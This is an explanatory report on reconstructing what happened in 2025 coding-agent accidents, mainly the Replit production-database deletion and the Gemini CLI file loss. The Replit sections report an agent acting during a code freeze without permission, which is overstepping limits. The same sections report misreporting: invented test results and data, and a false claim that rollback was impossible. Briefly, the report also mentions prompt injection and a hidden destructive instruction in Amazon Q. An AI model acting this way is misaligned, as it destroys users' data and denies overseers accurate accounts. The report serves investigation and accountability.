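# What could not be reconstructed after the coding-agent accidents of 2025

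## What a coding agent does and what records it leaves

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and query databases to carry out a user's request. In 2025 several such agents destroyed data that their users needed. After such an accident, people first want to know what ran on the machine, and often they can't determine this from the surviving records. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, one user posted under the title *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* that a project folder and everything else in its parent folder had vanished, and that the same thing then happened again. The title blames the agent, but later in the post the user is less sure and suggests that the cause may have been a macOS bug, a background process, or a cleanup command from the agent that deleted more than it should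 have.

### The agent loop

The program that the user installs is ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, that sends text to a model on the vendor's servers and acts on the model's replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other products work in much the same way.

The user types a request. The harness combines it with the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's own rule files and the name of the current folder, and sends all of this to the model. The text the model has when it chooses its next step is its context window (engineers also use the term for the largest amount of text a model can take in at once). The model then produces either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call. A tool call is one action that the model requests from the harness,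 such as a shell command or a database query, together with its result. The harness, not the model, runs the command, either at once or after the user approves it. It then adds the output to the earlier text and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model writes a closing message, and by Bolin's account a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

A setting controls how often the harness stops for approval. *How Claude Code works*, part of Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, describes a manual mode that requires the user's consent for every file edit and shell command, and an automatic mode in which a classifier screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. Many people turn the approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and describes users who approve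 everything blindly or switch on "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs unchecked.

The text in the context window grows with every step, and if it gets too long, the harness has to shorten it. It does this through compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost this way, and Zhong and colleagues count 28 reports in which that happened. The context window can therefore differ from the transcript, which is the stored sequence of user messages, model messages, tool calls and tool results in a session. For example, a transcript may contain an instruction to leave the database alone, even if that instruction had dropped out of the context window an hour before the agent touched the database.

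The context window can also contain text the user didn't write, because it includes files, web pages and command output. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone other than the user places instructions where an AI system will read and follow them.

### One small session and its traces

In an invented example, a developer who runs an online photo shop complains that the cache folder has grown too large and asks the agent to clear it. (A cache holds copies that a program can make again.) The agent makes three tool calls. It first lists the folder with `ls cache`, which returns the names of three subfolders, `pages`, `thumbs` and `originals`. It then deletes all three with `rm -rf cache/*`, which prints nothing and returns an exit code of 0, the number that signals success. Finally, it runs the database query `DELETE FROM cached_files`, which empties the table where the shop lists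 its cached pictures, and the database returns a count of 5,210 deleted rows. The agent reports that the cache is clear. A week later a customer orders a print, and it turns out that `originals` held the only copies of customers' photos.

The transcript has nearly all of this, in order, though the level of detail depends on the product. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) analyzes OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs commands on its owner's computer. OpenClaw's transcript links each tool call to its result with an identifier and adds a time and an error flag. For shell commands, it may also include the exit code. The operating system gives that code to the program that started the command and normally keeps no copy, so it is lost if the harness doesn't record it. Even a recorded zero wouldn't prove that `rm` deleted anything in the photo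 shop, because with the `-f` option it also returns zero when it finds nothing to delete.

Most of the other traces are system records, which are logs written by the operating system, the database, a cloud service or a code host rather than by the agent. The shell history would probably not include the `rm` command, because shells by default save only commands that someone enters at an interactive prompt, and a harness usually runs its commands another way. The file system records when the `cache` folder last changed. That time shows when the deletion happened but not which files were deleted, and it is replaced when the shop next writes a new file to the folder.

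The database log may record the query, when it ran and which account sent it, provided an administrator turned on statement logging, which PostgreSQL, for example, leaves off by default. The log would also show whether the query reached a development copy or the production database, which holds the application's live data. The transcript may not show this, because the query's text is the same in both cases and a setting elsewhere in the project determines which database receives it.

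The commit history is another record. A commit is a recorded change to a code repository, identified by a hash computed from its contents. Developers normally have the repository ignore cache folders, so here the history would contain nothing about `originals`. Even when the agent's work is code, commits preserve the result but not the steps that led to it. Researchers have also lacked records of these steps. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent sessions on the code host GitHub, notes that an earlier collection of agents' proposed code changes did not include the logs behind them.

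The vendor's server log can also hold what the harness sent and what the model returned. Every request contains the conversation so far, including tool results, so the log is potentially the fullest copy of the session outside the user's machine. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, also lists the usage and billing records that providers typically keep, which can at least show when a session took place.

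### Who holds the records, and for how long

| Record | Who holds it | How long it usually lasts | Can the agent alter or erase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The user, for an agent on the user's machine; the vendor, for one in the vendor's cloud | 30 days by default in Claude Code; varies by product | Yes, if it is a local file |
| Exit code | Whoever holds the transcript | As long as the transcript, if the harness saved it | As for the transcript |
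| Shell history | The user | Until newer lines push it out | Yes |
| File timestamps | The user's file system | Until the next change | Yes |
| Database log | The database's operator or cloud host | As the operator sets it | Only with administrator rights |
| Commit history | The user and the code host | Indefinitely | The local copy, yes; the host's copy only if its rules allow |
| Vendor's server log | The vendor | 30 days is common; nothing under some contracts | Not in normal operation |

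An agent running on the user's machine has the user's privileges, so it can accidentally delete anything the user could. Claude Code stores its transcripts as plain text in a hidden folder inside the user's home folder, and Anthropic notes that only ordinary file permissions protect them. A command that deletes the home folder also deletes the transcripts. In December 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted such a command, in which the agent had included the home folder by mistake. Google's Antigravity has a similar weakness. In a forum post titled *[Bug] When a user clears the .gemini folder*, a user who had deleted that local folder could still see the list of past conversations but could not open them.

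Other records expire. In October 2025 Willison noticed that Claude Code held 379 megabytes of full session logs on his computer and deleted them after 30 days unless the user changed a setting. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. On its own servers, Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days under standard commercial terms, for five years when a consumer allows its use in training, and not at all for organisations with a zero-retention agreement. These periods are short for users who discover damage late. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 coding-agent episodes from public GitHub issues. In 16 of them the user noticed only after the damage, and nobody noticed before the action began in any of the 30.

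Users also cannot read some of the records they hold. Codex receives the model's reasoning from OpenAI's server as a short summary plus an encrypted block, and after a compaction it receives another encrypted item in place of the old conversation. Both encrypted items are on the user's side of the connection, but only OpenAI's server can decrypt them.

Many tools also save checkpoints, which record a project's state so that it can be restored if something goes wrong. Restoring a checkpoint is called a rollback. In Claude Code, checkpoints cover files but not databases or other remote systems, and a rollback can overwrite the damaged state that an investigator would want to examine.

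### Six questions to ask of an accident

An investigator who comes to the photo shop, or to any of the real accidents of 2025, needs answers to six questions:

1. What command ran?
2. What did it return?
3. What had the agent been shown when it chose the command?
4. Who or what permitted it?
5. What did it damage?
6. Why did the agent choose it?

Where the surviving records cannot answer one of these, the incident has a reconstruction gap.

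The transcript is the natural place to look for a command and its result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, distinguishes a malfunctioning tool from a wrong choice of tool, wrong arguments and a wrong order of calls. In the photo shop, the arguments were too broad. If the agent had put a stray space into the command and run `rm -rf cache /*`, it would have started deleting everything on the computer, which is a different error with a different remedy. A user's complaint that "the agent deleted my files" fits both errors, so investigators need the exact characters of the command. They can check the transcript against system records. Gruber and Hilgert suggest that a tool call which appears in OpenClaw's log but not in its transcript may be a sign of tampering.

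It is harder to recover what the agent had been shown. OpenClaw does not store the context window it assembles for each step, so an investigator has to rebuild it from the transcript, the compaction marks and memory files that may have changed since. When a vendor runs the agent's model, the closest record to the original context is the request in the vendor's log, if the vendor kept it.

An agent's permission settings don't show whether the software enforced them. Yan describes a developer who had written rules forbidding Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to delete branches of a repository. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch anyway, twice, because the software didn't enforce the rules for shell commands. A copy of the settings would have wrongly suggested that the deletions were blocked. Only a record of the permission check, made when the agent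 issued the command, could have shown whether the command was allowed. Public sources rarely include that detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events but left the performance of safeguards out of its statistics because the sources covered it too poorly. A record of human approval also doesn't show whether the person knew what the command would do. Zhong and colleagues observe that an approval prompt displays the command and not its effects, so the photo shop's owner could have approved the `rm` without learning that it would delete `originals`.

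Investigators must rely mostly on system records and backups to establish what an agent damaged. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that the deployer's logs are more useful for understanding an agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may be more useful for understanding its effects. The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for these records. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of cases where a report made the agent's reaction clear, the agent had carried on as if nothing were wrong.

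The last and hardest of the six is the reason for the choice. In the photo shop, the listing had put the name `originals` into the context window one step before the deletion. The transcript does not show whether the model took it for one more kind of cached file or gave the name no weight. Some products store the model's written reasoning, but vendors often release only a summary, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that such text does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators can also ask the agent, but the agent's own account, meaning what it says afterwards about what it did and why, is new model output, and its worth as evidence is a separate subject. A rerun may not help either, since the same input can lead to a different action. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a complete set of inputs would not guarantee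 a single explanation.

The best attempt so far to explain such incidents is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. The researchers had every full transcript. They could also stop a session just before the harmful step and have the same model choose again five times with one thing changed, such as adding a warning or removing the user's request for that step. They counted the changed factor as a cause if the change at least halved the harm and a neutral note of equal length did not. By this fairly strict test, they found at least one cause in 118 of 208 harmful sessions and none in the other 90. Hardly any outside investigator of a real accident will have full transcripts and the ability to rerun the session this way, so these results give a rough upper limit on what such an investigator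 could explain.

### The accidents with a public paper trail

The best-documented cases of 2025 involved six products. Replit's agent and Google's Gemini CLI destroyed data in July, and the same month Amazon's Q extension shipped with a hidden instruction to destroy data. Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code destroyed data late in the year, and in December Amazon's cloud business had an outage that press reports attributed to its Kiro agent. These cases were chosen for the amount of public material about them, not the size of the loss, so they don't show how often agents do this. They do belong to a common type. Wang and colleagues found 199 agent incidents that met their criteria between January 2025 and October 2026. Coding agents were the largest group, with 67. Of the 199 incidents, 72 did harm outside a test or demonstration, and data loss was the most frequent harm among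 them.

Even for most of the best-documented cases, the public record consists of one user's posts and a company's reply. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after the company whose data Replit's agent deleted, lists five reports, and its *Gemini CLI* page lists one. Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases depend on news articles and voluntary submissions and do not contain the agents' activity logs. Yan graded the evidence for the mechanism in each of the 30 episodes. In 12, the only evidence was the reporter's own account. Someone had reproduced the problem in 14, the source code confirmed the mechanism in three, and a maintainer of the software confirmed it in one.

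According to Wang and colleagues, incident reports seldom give the model's version, the vendor's instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. When they rebuilt the Kiro deletion as a cloud-operations task, none of the models they tried caused the harm. They attribute this to the incident report, which describes the destructive command but very little of the session before it.

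## The Replit agent and the deleted production database, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build and host apps by describing them to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. The code, the database and the agent all run on Replit's servers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, tried the service and wrote about it on X almost every day. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his production database. Athrappully reported in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (2025) that the thread drew almost 2.5 million views. The public evidence doesn't establish which command emptied the database, or when.

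### From the first prompt to the rollback

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) puts Lemkin's posts in date order. Lemkin, who describes himself as a non-coder, began on 10 July. On 13 July he complained that the agent had added invented people to the app's database and had overwritten the database without asking. On 16 July the agent wrote that it had made up test results. Lemkin kept using it, and by 17 July he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

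Lemkin also tried to impose a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change an app's code, by telling the agent not to make changes. By the agent's account, the project's `replit.md`, a file of standing instructions, contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters during the freeze, but some may have been about something else. The Register takes the same number from a video Lemkin posted on LinkedIn and quotes it right after his complaint that the agent had created 4,000 fictional people, so he may have been telling it not to invent data.

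The deletion happened late on 17 July or early on 18 July. Lemkin wrote on the 18th that the previous day had ended well, with the app's core pages rewritten, "and then" the agent deleted the database. Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* puts this on day 8 of the trial and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts it on day 9, but neither gives a time.

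Most of what the public knows about the next few hours comes from screenshots of the agent's messages. In one, the agent wrote that the app had been working when Lemkin last logged in but the database now looked empty, and suggested that something had cleared the data in the meantime. Lemkin posted that there would be hell to pay if Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now". He then asked the agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze", and it answered yes in nearly the same words.

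The agent then named the command it had run without permission, `npm run db:push`, and explained that it had "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database. It listed the instructions it had broken and, when Lemkin asked it to rate how severe its actions were, gave itself 95 out of 100. It also told him that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database, but Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his post about this with the date 18 July, while The Register dates it to 19 July.

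Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July. He confirmed that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He wrote that his staff had worked through the weekend and had begun to give each app separate databases for development and production. Replit kept backups, he added, and could restore a whole project with one click. He promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, and a fix to make the agent search Replit's documentation. He said he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning and would refund him. NDTV quotes him as promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

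### The promised postmortem

Replit appears never to have published a postmortem about the deletion. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), part of a catalogue of company blogs, lists seven Replit posts for that month, none of which is a postmortem. The closest is *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a 589-word post from 29 July. Plushcap's summary of it describes new safety features and mentions Lemkin's loss as the kind of accident they should prevent, but gives no sequence of events.

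Replit does sometimes explain its failures in public. Earlier the same month, a post on its new pricing covered a billing error of 11 July that had affected around 6% of paying users. In December 2023 it published an update about a hosting outage. The company may have given Lemkin its findings privately, but outsiders cannot check them.

Masad, Replit's chief executive, talked to *Fast Company*, which ran an exclusive under the headline "What really happened when AI agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database". A University of Alicante blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, reproduces the article's opening, in which Lemkin tells the agent to freeze the code and later finds that it has erased all the project's records. The magazine reports that Replit was able to recover the data, while Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it himself. Masad's interview is testimony, and without the logs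 an outsider can't tell whether he was describing what staff had found in Replit's records or repeating what the agent had told Lemkin.

### What outsiders have to work with

The surviving public evidence consists of Lemkin's posts, his screenshots, the LinkedIn video, SaaStr's later article, and Masad's statements. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The screenshots mostly show messages the agent wrote to him after the loss, so they are poor evidence of the tool calls and results that came before it.

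The transcript, the list of checkpoints and any database log also seem never to have become public. Replit presumably held most of these. According to The Stack, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so whichever service ran those models for Replit also received the text of the conversation as it grew.

Reporters had few other sources, so they relied on the agent's own account for the facts. Nearly every article says that the database held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,196 companies. These figures come from a message quoted in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, in which the agent wrote that it had deleted "1,206 real executives and 1,196+ real companies". Fortune rounded them to more than 1,200 and over 1,190. SaaStr's article repeats the agent's figures exactly, including the plus sign.

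That plus sign is odd, because a row count returns an exact number. The agent also can't have counted the rows after they were gone. It may have taken the figures from an earlier query that was still in its context window, or from a description of the project. It may also have made them up, since by Lemkin's account it had already filled a database with fictional people. A quick count of the rows after the rollback would have settled whether the figures were right, but none of the reports gives one.

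At least one of the agent's other statements doesn't fit the dates. It wrote that it had "destroyed months of your work in seconds", and 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* accordingly reported that Lemkin had spent months on the database. But he had started the app on 10 July, so the work on Replit was about a week old, though some of the contact data may have been older.

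### Did the command empty the database?

The agent reported that it ran `npm run db:push` because its queries had returned no data. If the database was already empty, that command didn't empty it. Most press accounts repeat the agent's explanation and also say that the command deleted the data, without addressing this problem. Gizmodo, for example, reported that the agent detected what looked like an empty database and then ran a command that deleted it.

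`npm run db:push` runs whatever the project has defined under the name `db:push`. Normally, that is the push command of Drizzle, a library that connects an app's code to its database. Drizzle compares the tables and columns that the code calls for with those in the database, and changes the database to match. It doesn't compare the rows inside the tables, but a push can still destroy data, for instance by removing a table that the code no longer defines. In one help request, *drizzle-kit push tells me it found data-loss statements*, the user reports that the tool asked for confirmation before deleting tables. An agent can also give that confirmation, or start the command with an option that skips the question.

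In 80 Level's transcription, the agent added that it had thought the push was safe because Drizzle reported "No changes detected". Drizzle gives that message when the structures already match and it has nothing to do. If the message came from the push itself, the push deleted nothing, and the tables were still there with the right columns but without their rows. But PC Gamer reports that the agent, when asked about a rollback, said the command had dropped the tables and replaced them with empty ones. A push that did this would have found changes to make, so the agent's two statements can't both be true of the same run.

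At least three sequences are possible.

| Possible sequence | Statements in favour | Statements against | What a copy of the app's database from just before the push would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The push deleted the data, and the empty query results were a false alarm | The agent's confession; its claim that the command dropped the tables | "No changes detected"; the agent's suggestion that the data had gone before Lemkin returned | All the rows |
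| Something else deleted the data earlier, and the push did nothing | "No changes detected"; the same suggestion about the time of the loss | The agent's confession | Empty tables |
| The app was reading a different, empty database | "No changes detected" | The agent's confession; Masad's statement that the agent deleted data | Empty tables, with the rows intact in another database |

A query with a wrong filter can return no rows from a full table, and an agent could mistake that for an empty database and try to repair it.

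A test or a script that loads sample data could also have cleared the tables some time before the agent queried them. Lemkin had complained on 13 July that the agent overwrote the database. A few days after the incident, according to The Register, he found that Replit couldn't guarantee that a unit test (an automatic check of a small piece of code) would run without deleting a database. Masad's statement is also consistent with an earlier deletion, because he blamed the agent but named no command in the reply that the press quoted.

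Other Replit customers have described problems resembling a mix-up between databases. In the forum post *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, the agent created a second database for a user and then reported that all the tables were empty. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user's app had connected to the wrong production database, and it took him eight hours to get the agent to help find the right one. Lemkin later told Fortune that he shouldn't have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", and that if he had challenged this he would have found it was wrong. He more likely meant that the loss wasn't permanent, since SaaStr's article still calls it a deletion, but taken literally his statement means that no deletion happened.

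In one of its messages, the agent recalled that Lemkin had immediately objected with "No" and "Stop", but too late. He must therefore have been at his keyboard when it ran the command. If that command was the push, and the data vanished while he was away, then the data was lost before the push. On balance, I think the deletion probably did come earlier, but this conclusion rests on Drizzle output that only the agent reported.

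The order of events also matters to the claim that the agent lied. SaaStr's article says that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, and the agent's first message, which suggested that something had cleared the data, can look like concealment. If the deletion had happened in another chat or had dropped out of the context window, the model had no information about it and the message was a fair guess. If the deletion was still in the context window, the message was misleading. Only the text that Replit sent to the model at that step would show whether the deletion was in the context window.

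Two kinds of record could settle the order of events. One is a statement log from the database, which would list each destructive command with its time if Replit had switched logging on. The other is the change history kept by Neon, the hosted PostgreSQL service that Replit's databases ran on. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains that Neon tracks all changes to the data and typically retains them for up to seven days, and that Replit could rewind a database to any point in that window.

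An investigator at Replit could have taken the time of the push from the transcript and opened the database as it stood one second earlier. Rows still in the tables would point to the push as the cause. If the tables were already empty, the investigator could rule out the push and keep halving the remaining time to find when the rows disappeared. Seven days contain 604,800 seconds, so if the data vanished only once, at most 20 checks would find the second when it happened. The transcript would then show whether the agent was running anything at that moment.

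PostgreSQL keeps a running total of the rows deleted from each table, which could have been used to test the claim about dropped tables. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a case in which tables had lost their contents but these totals were near zero. A mass deletion of rows would have raised the totals, whereas a dropped and recreated table starts again from zero, so the investigators concluded that the tables had been dropped. In Lemkin's case, somebody would have had to read the totals before the rollback replaced the database.

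### Recovery and the loss of evidence

Replit had introduced the relevant form of checkpoint only two months earlier. As Soto describes it, each checkpoint paired a commit of the code with a point in the database's history. When a user previewed a checkpoint, Replit requested a branch from Neon, a separate working copy of the database as it stood at that point. Neon could supply one instantly because a branch shares its unchanged data with the original. Replit then loaded the matching commit, which included the agent's memory, so that the agent "resets to what it knew at that point in time". If the user then rolled back, the branch replaced the current database.

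Restoring everything together helps a user who wants a working app but can deprive an investigator of evidence. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback as "discarding all changes made after that point", including database changes and the conversation with the agent. In Lemkin's case, a rollback would have discarded the emptied tables and the part of the session in which the agent ran the command. It would also have erased the agent's memory of the episode, making later questions to it even less useful. The screenshots survive because Lemkin posted them.

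It is unclear whether the rollback erased this material or only hid it from him. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a later version of the documentation, says that after rolling back, users can roll forward to a later checkpoint, which would be impossible if Replit had deleted it. But there may not have been a checkpoint from after the loss, and the documentation doesn't establish how the July 2025 version worked. Neon's *Building Versioning for AI-Generated Apps*, which is about a different app builder, describes a plan by Neon's engineers to replace rollback by timestamp with stored snapshots, partly so that users can move between versions "without losing intermediate history".

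*Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* (Brewster and Chávez) describes a storage system, in use since 2023, that keeps versions of each project's files in Google's cloud. These versions would help little here, because a push changes the database and normally doesn't change the files. In a forum thread, *Rollback Disabled and Suggestion to Create a New Chat*, someone writing on Replit's behalf says that the agent makes a commit before and after each action. For a push, the code in those two commits could be identical, but their times might still help to date the command.

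The database history was the better evidence, but it was due to expire on about 25 July, seven days after the loss and five days after Masad promised the postmortem. Other users have run into the same limit. *Lost of database records* is a user's account of losing his data on a Sunday, getting an error when he tried to restore it, and still waiting for Replit's support staff on the Friday, with the seven days nearly over. In Lemkin's case, Replit's engineers could have kept the evidence at almost no cost by making a branch of the emptied database before anyone restored it. Whether they made one, then or later in the week, is not public.

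### The false claim about rollback, and the sceptics

The agent's statement that rollback was impossible could have done more harm than the deletion, since Lemkin might have believed it until the history expired. SaaStr's article says the statement "nearly prevented data recovery". Masad said the agent made it because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

Missing documentation may explain why the agent didn't know about the feature. The forum thread on disabled rollbacks suggests another possible explanation. Replit had at some point switched rollback off for older chats, where the code and database histories no longer matched, and an agent with that information could have applied it to the wrong case. Neither possibility explains the agent's more specific claim that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Neon kept the history separately from the live tables, and a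 push cannot delete it. The agent seems to have made that part up, and research on how well models explain their own actions, covered in a later section, makes this less surprising.

Some observers thought the affair was overblown. The Stack called it a storm in a "vibe-coded teacup". It argued that "production" was a grand word for a pet project Lemkin had built quickly to test Replit, and that he had accepted a chatbot's claim about the rollback feature, which the quick-start guide plainly described. The criticism about the guide is fair, though limited, since he would have learned to try a rollback from a few minutes' reading.

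However, Replit marketed the service to people who can't program, and for them the agent is the obvious place to ask how the product works. Careful reading couldn't have given Lemkin a safe setup either, because Replit apps then used one database for both development and live data. According to SaaStr's article, he and his colleagues had never imagined this. The sceptics have a better case on the scale of the damage. The agent was the source of the claims that business operations were "completely down" and that users were locked out, and the reports offer no independent evidence that anyone depended on the app. But Masad himself called the database a production database, and the size of the project has no bearing on which command emptied it.

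### What Replit changed

Replit launched separate development and production databases on 21 July, at first as a beta for new apps. It said it would move existing apps automatically, although a later Replit guide has instructions for owners of some apps to export and move their data by hand. By 1 August, according to Replit's changelog, the agent could consult the company's documentation. Replit later released the planning mode as Plan Mode. Its announcement, excerpted by PulseAugur, describes the mode as a space for discussing tasks without changing code.

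Separating the development and production databases helps protect live data and narrows a later investigation. According to Replit's current database documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. If live data disappears from an app set up this way, the investigator can start with the remaining routes, such as the app's own code, an edit by the owner, or the publishing step. When the owner publishes a new version, Replit uses Drizzle's tool to apply structural changes from the development database to the production one. An agent that removes a table in development can therefore still cause the loss of live data after its session has ended, through a publishing step that a person approved.

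The separation also makes it easier to recover without destroying evidence. Under the current rules in Replit's *Data Recovery*, rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the production database, so a user can repair the code and leave the damaged data in place for inspection. Restoring the production database is a separate operation that replaces the live data, and the user can't return to the damaged state afterwards.

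Plan Mode prevents accidents while it is on. It would have let Lemkin keep discussing the app during his freeze, but SaaStr doubted in its article that it amounts to a true code freeze, since the user has to leave the mode to get any work done. Neither change creates a record of the commands the agent ran, their output, or the text in the model's context. SaaStr asked for such a record, an audit trail of every decision, code change and deployment, but the fixes Masad announced on 20 July did not include one.

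## Gemini CLI and the lost files, July 2025

A few days after the Replit deletion, Anuraag Gupta mistakenly reported that Gemini CLI had destroyed the files in one of his folders. Several news sites reported the loss as fact before he found the files at the top level of his C: drive. Unlike Lemkin, Gupta had published a copy of his terminal session, so outsiders could compare his explanation with the commands. Several readers did and found that the explanation couldn't be right.

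### The request and the search

Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware, describes himself as a curious product manager, not a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He had been trying Claude Code in a test folder and wanted to see how Gemini CLI compared. The site frontpage reproduces a long discussion from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that quotes much of the session. Gupta asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was in and move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project".

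The agent answered that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files, and ran two commands:

- `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`
- `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The two dots stand for the folder one level up, in this case Gupta's desktop. `mkdir` printed no error. After the `move`, the agent listed the old folder and found subfolders but no files, so it then moved the subfolders individually.

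Gupta then looked at his desktop and found no new folder. He asked the agent to undo the move. It searched several times, found nothing, and wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". It said the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". It added that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty.

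Those limits can't have been as strict as the agent's messages suggested. One reader pointed out that the agent had worked around them, despite its repeated messages that it could work only inside the project folder. Its shell commands had just moved files out of the folder, and another shell command could probably have listed the rest of the drive.

### What the published session contains

Gupta attached the session to a bug report in Gemini CLI's GitHub repository. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* (2025) links to it as the "full powershell conversation". The passages readers quoted include Gupta's requests, the agent's comments, the commands and some of their output. The attachment is a copy of what appeared in a terminal window, which can be less than what the harness sent to the model.

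The exit code of the `mkdir` command would have shown whether Windows had created a folder. Gupta's explanation and the agent's both depended on `mkdir` having failed, and readers argued about this at length, but nobody quoted an exit code.

*Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, a page of Gemini CLI's 2025 documentation, lists what the tool returned: the command, the folder it ran in, its normal output, its error output and its exit code. The page advises checking the error fields and exit code to see whether a command worked. The model probably had this information in its context window when it guessed that a command had failed silently. A user who copied text from the terminal may not have received it, and Gemini CLI did not yet save sessions in the fuller form that a later section describes.

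Gupta suggested that the many error codes `mkdir` can return might have confused the agent. One reader replied that programs normally check only whether the code is zero. The absence of an error message is also evidence that the command didn't fail, because `mkdir` normally prints one when it can't create a folder.

Even the exit code would have answered only half the question, because it wouldn't have shown where the folder was. The folder field in Gemini CLI's result doesn't show that either, since it gives the directory where the command ran rather than the location the command's path pointed to.

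The label "powershell conversation" is also a little misleading. Windows has two common command shells, the older Command Prompt (`cmd.exe`) and the newer PowerShell. Gupta seems to have started Gemini CLI from PowerShell, but according to the 2025 documentation, the tool ran its commands on Windows through `cmd.exe`. `move` works differently in the two shells, so anyone who tested his explanation in PowerShell would have tested the wrong command.

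### Gupta's explanation

Gupta published his analysis on 25 July, according to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). He admitted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the technical part with the help of AI, and he asked experts to correct it.

In his account, `mkdir` failed and the agent didn't notice. When the destination of a `move` doesn't exist, Windows treats it as a new name for the file. The first `move` therefore renamed a file to `anuraag_xyz project`, and each later one replaced that file with the next, until only the last file was left.

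Gupta's explanation is partly correct. If a user moves a single file to a destination that doesn't exist, `move` renames the file, as does the Linux command `mv`. The explanation sounds plausible because the same command can move or rename a file, depending on whether the destination exists. But Gupta cited a page of Microsoft's documentation for the overwriting, and at least three readers who opened it found no mention of that behavior. His post also said the renamed file would be in the current folder, but a path beginning with `..` would have put it one level up.

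### A test with three files

Suppose a desktop folder called `test` contains three files, `a`, `b` and `c`, and the agent runs `mkdir "..\new"` and then `move * "..\new"`. The disk would end up in a different state under each explanation of the loss.

| Explanation | What should be on the disk afterwards |
|---|---|
| `mkdir` failed, and the files overwrote one another | No files in `test`; one file called `new` on the desktop, with the contents of `c`; `a` and `b` gone |
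| `mkdir` created the folder in an unexpected place | No files in `test`; nothing new on the desktop; `a`, `b` and `c` intact somewhere else |
| The moves failed, and the files were lost in some other way | `a`, `b` and `c` still in `test` just after the `move`, and missing only after some later event |

The overwriting explanation fails because the Command Prompt doesn't carry out that `move`. Two readers pointed out that `move` stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" when the asterisk matches several files and the destination isn't an existing folder. All three files would then still be in `test`. If the asterisk matched only one file, `move` would rename it, and there would be nothing to overwrite.

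The agent used one command with an asterisk for all the files, so the following risk of overwriting doesn't apply. Three separate commands might have overwritten files, because the first would have renamed `a` to `new` and the second would have found a file of that name already there. By default, `move` asks for confirmation before it replaces a file, except when it runs from a batch file (a script of saved commands). One reader tried it at the prompt and was asked whether to overwrite, with the choices yes, no or all. It isn't clear which rule applies to a single command that another program passes to `cmd.exe`, as Gemini CLI did.

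PowerShell wouldn't produce Gupta's result either. Its `move` is short for a different command, `Move-Item`. With the same three files and no destination folder, it would rename `a` to `new`, then report errors for `b` and `c` because `new` already exists. The renamed file would be the first of the three, whereas Gupta thought the last one had survived. `Move-Item` overwrites an existing file only if the user adds `-Force`.

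The subfolders were not at risk of being overwritten, because if the destination had been missing, the first subfolder would have taken the new name and the next would have gone inside it.

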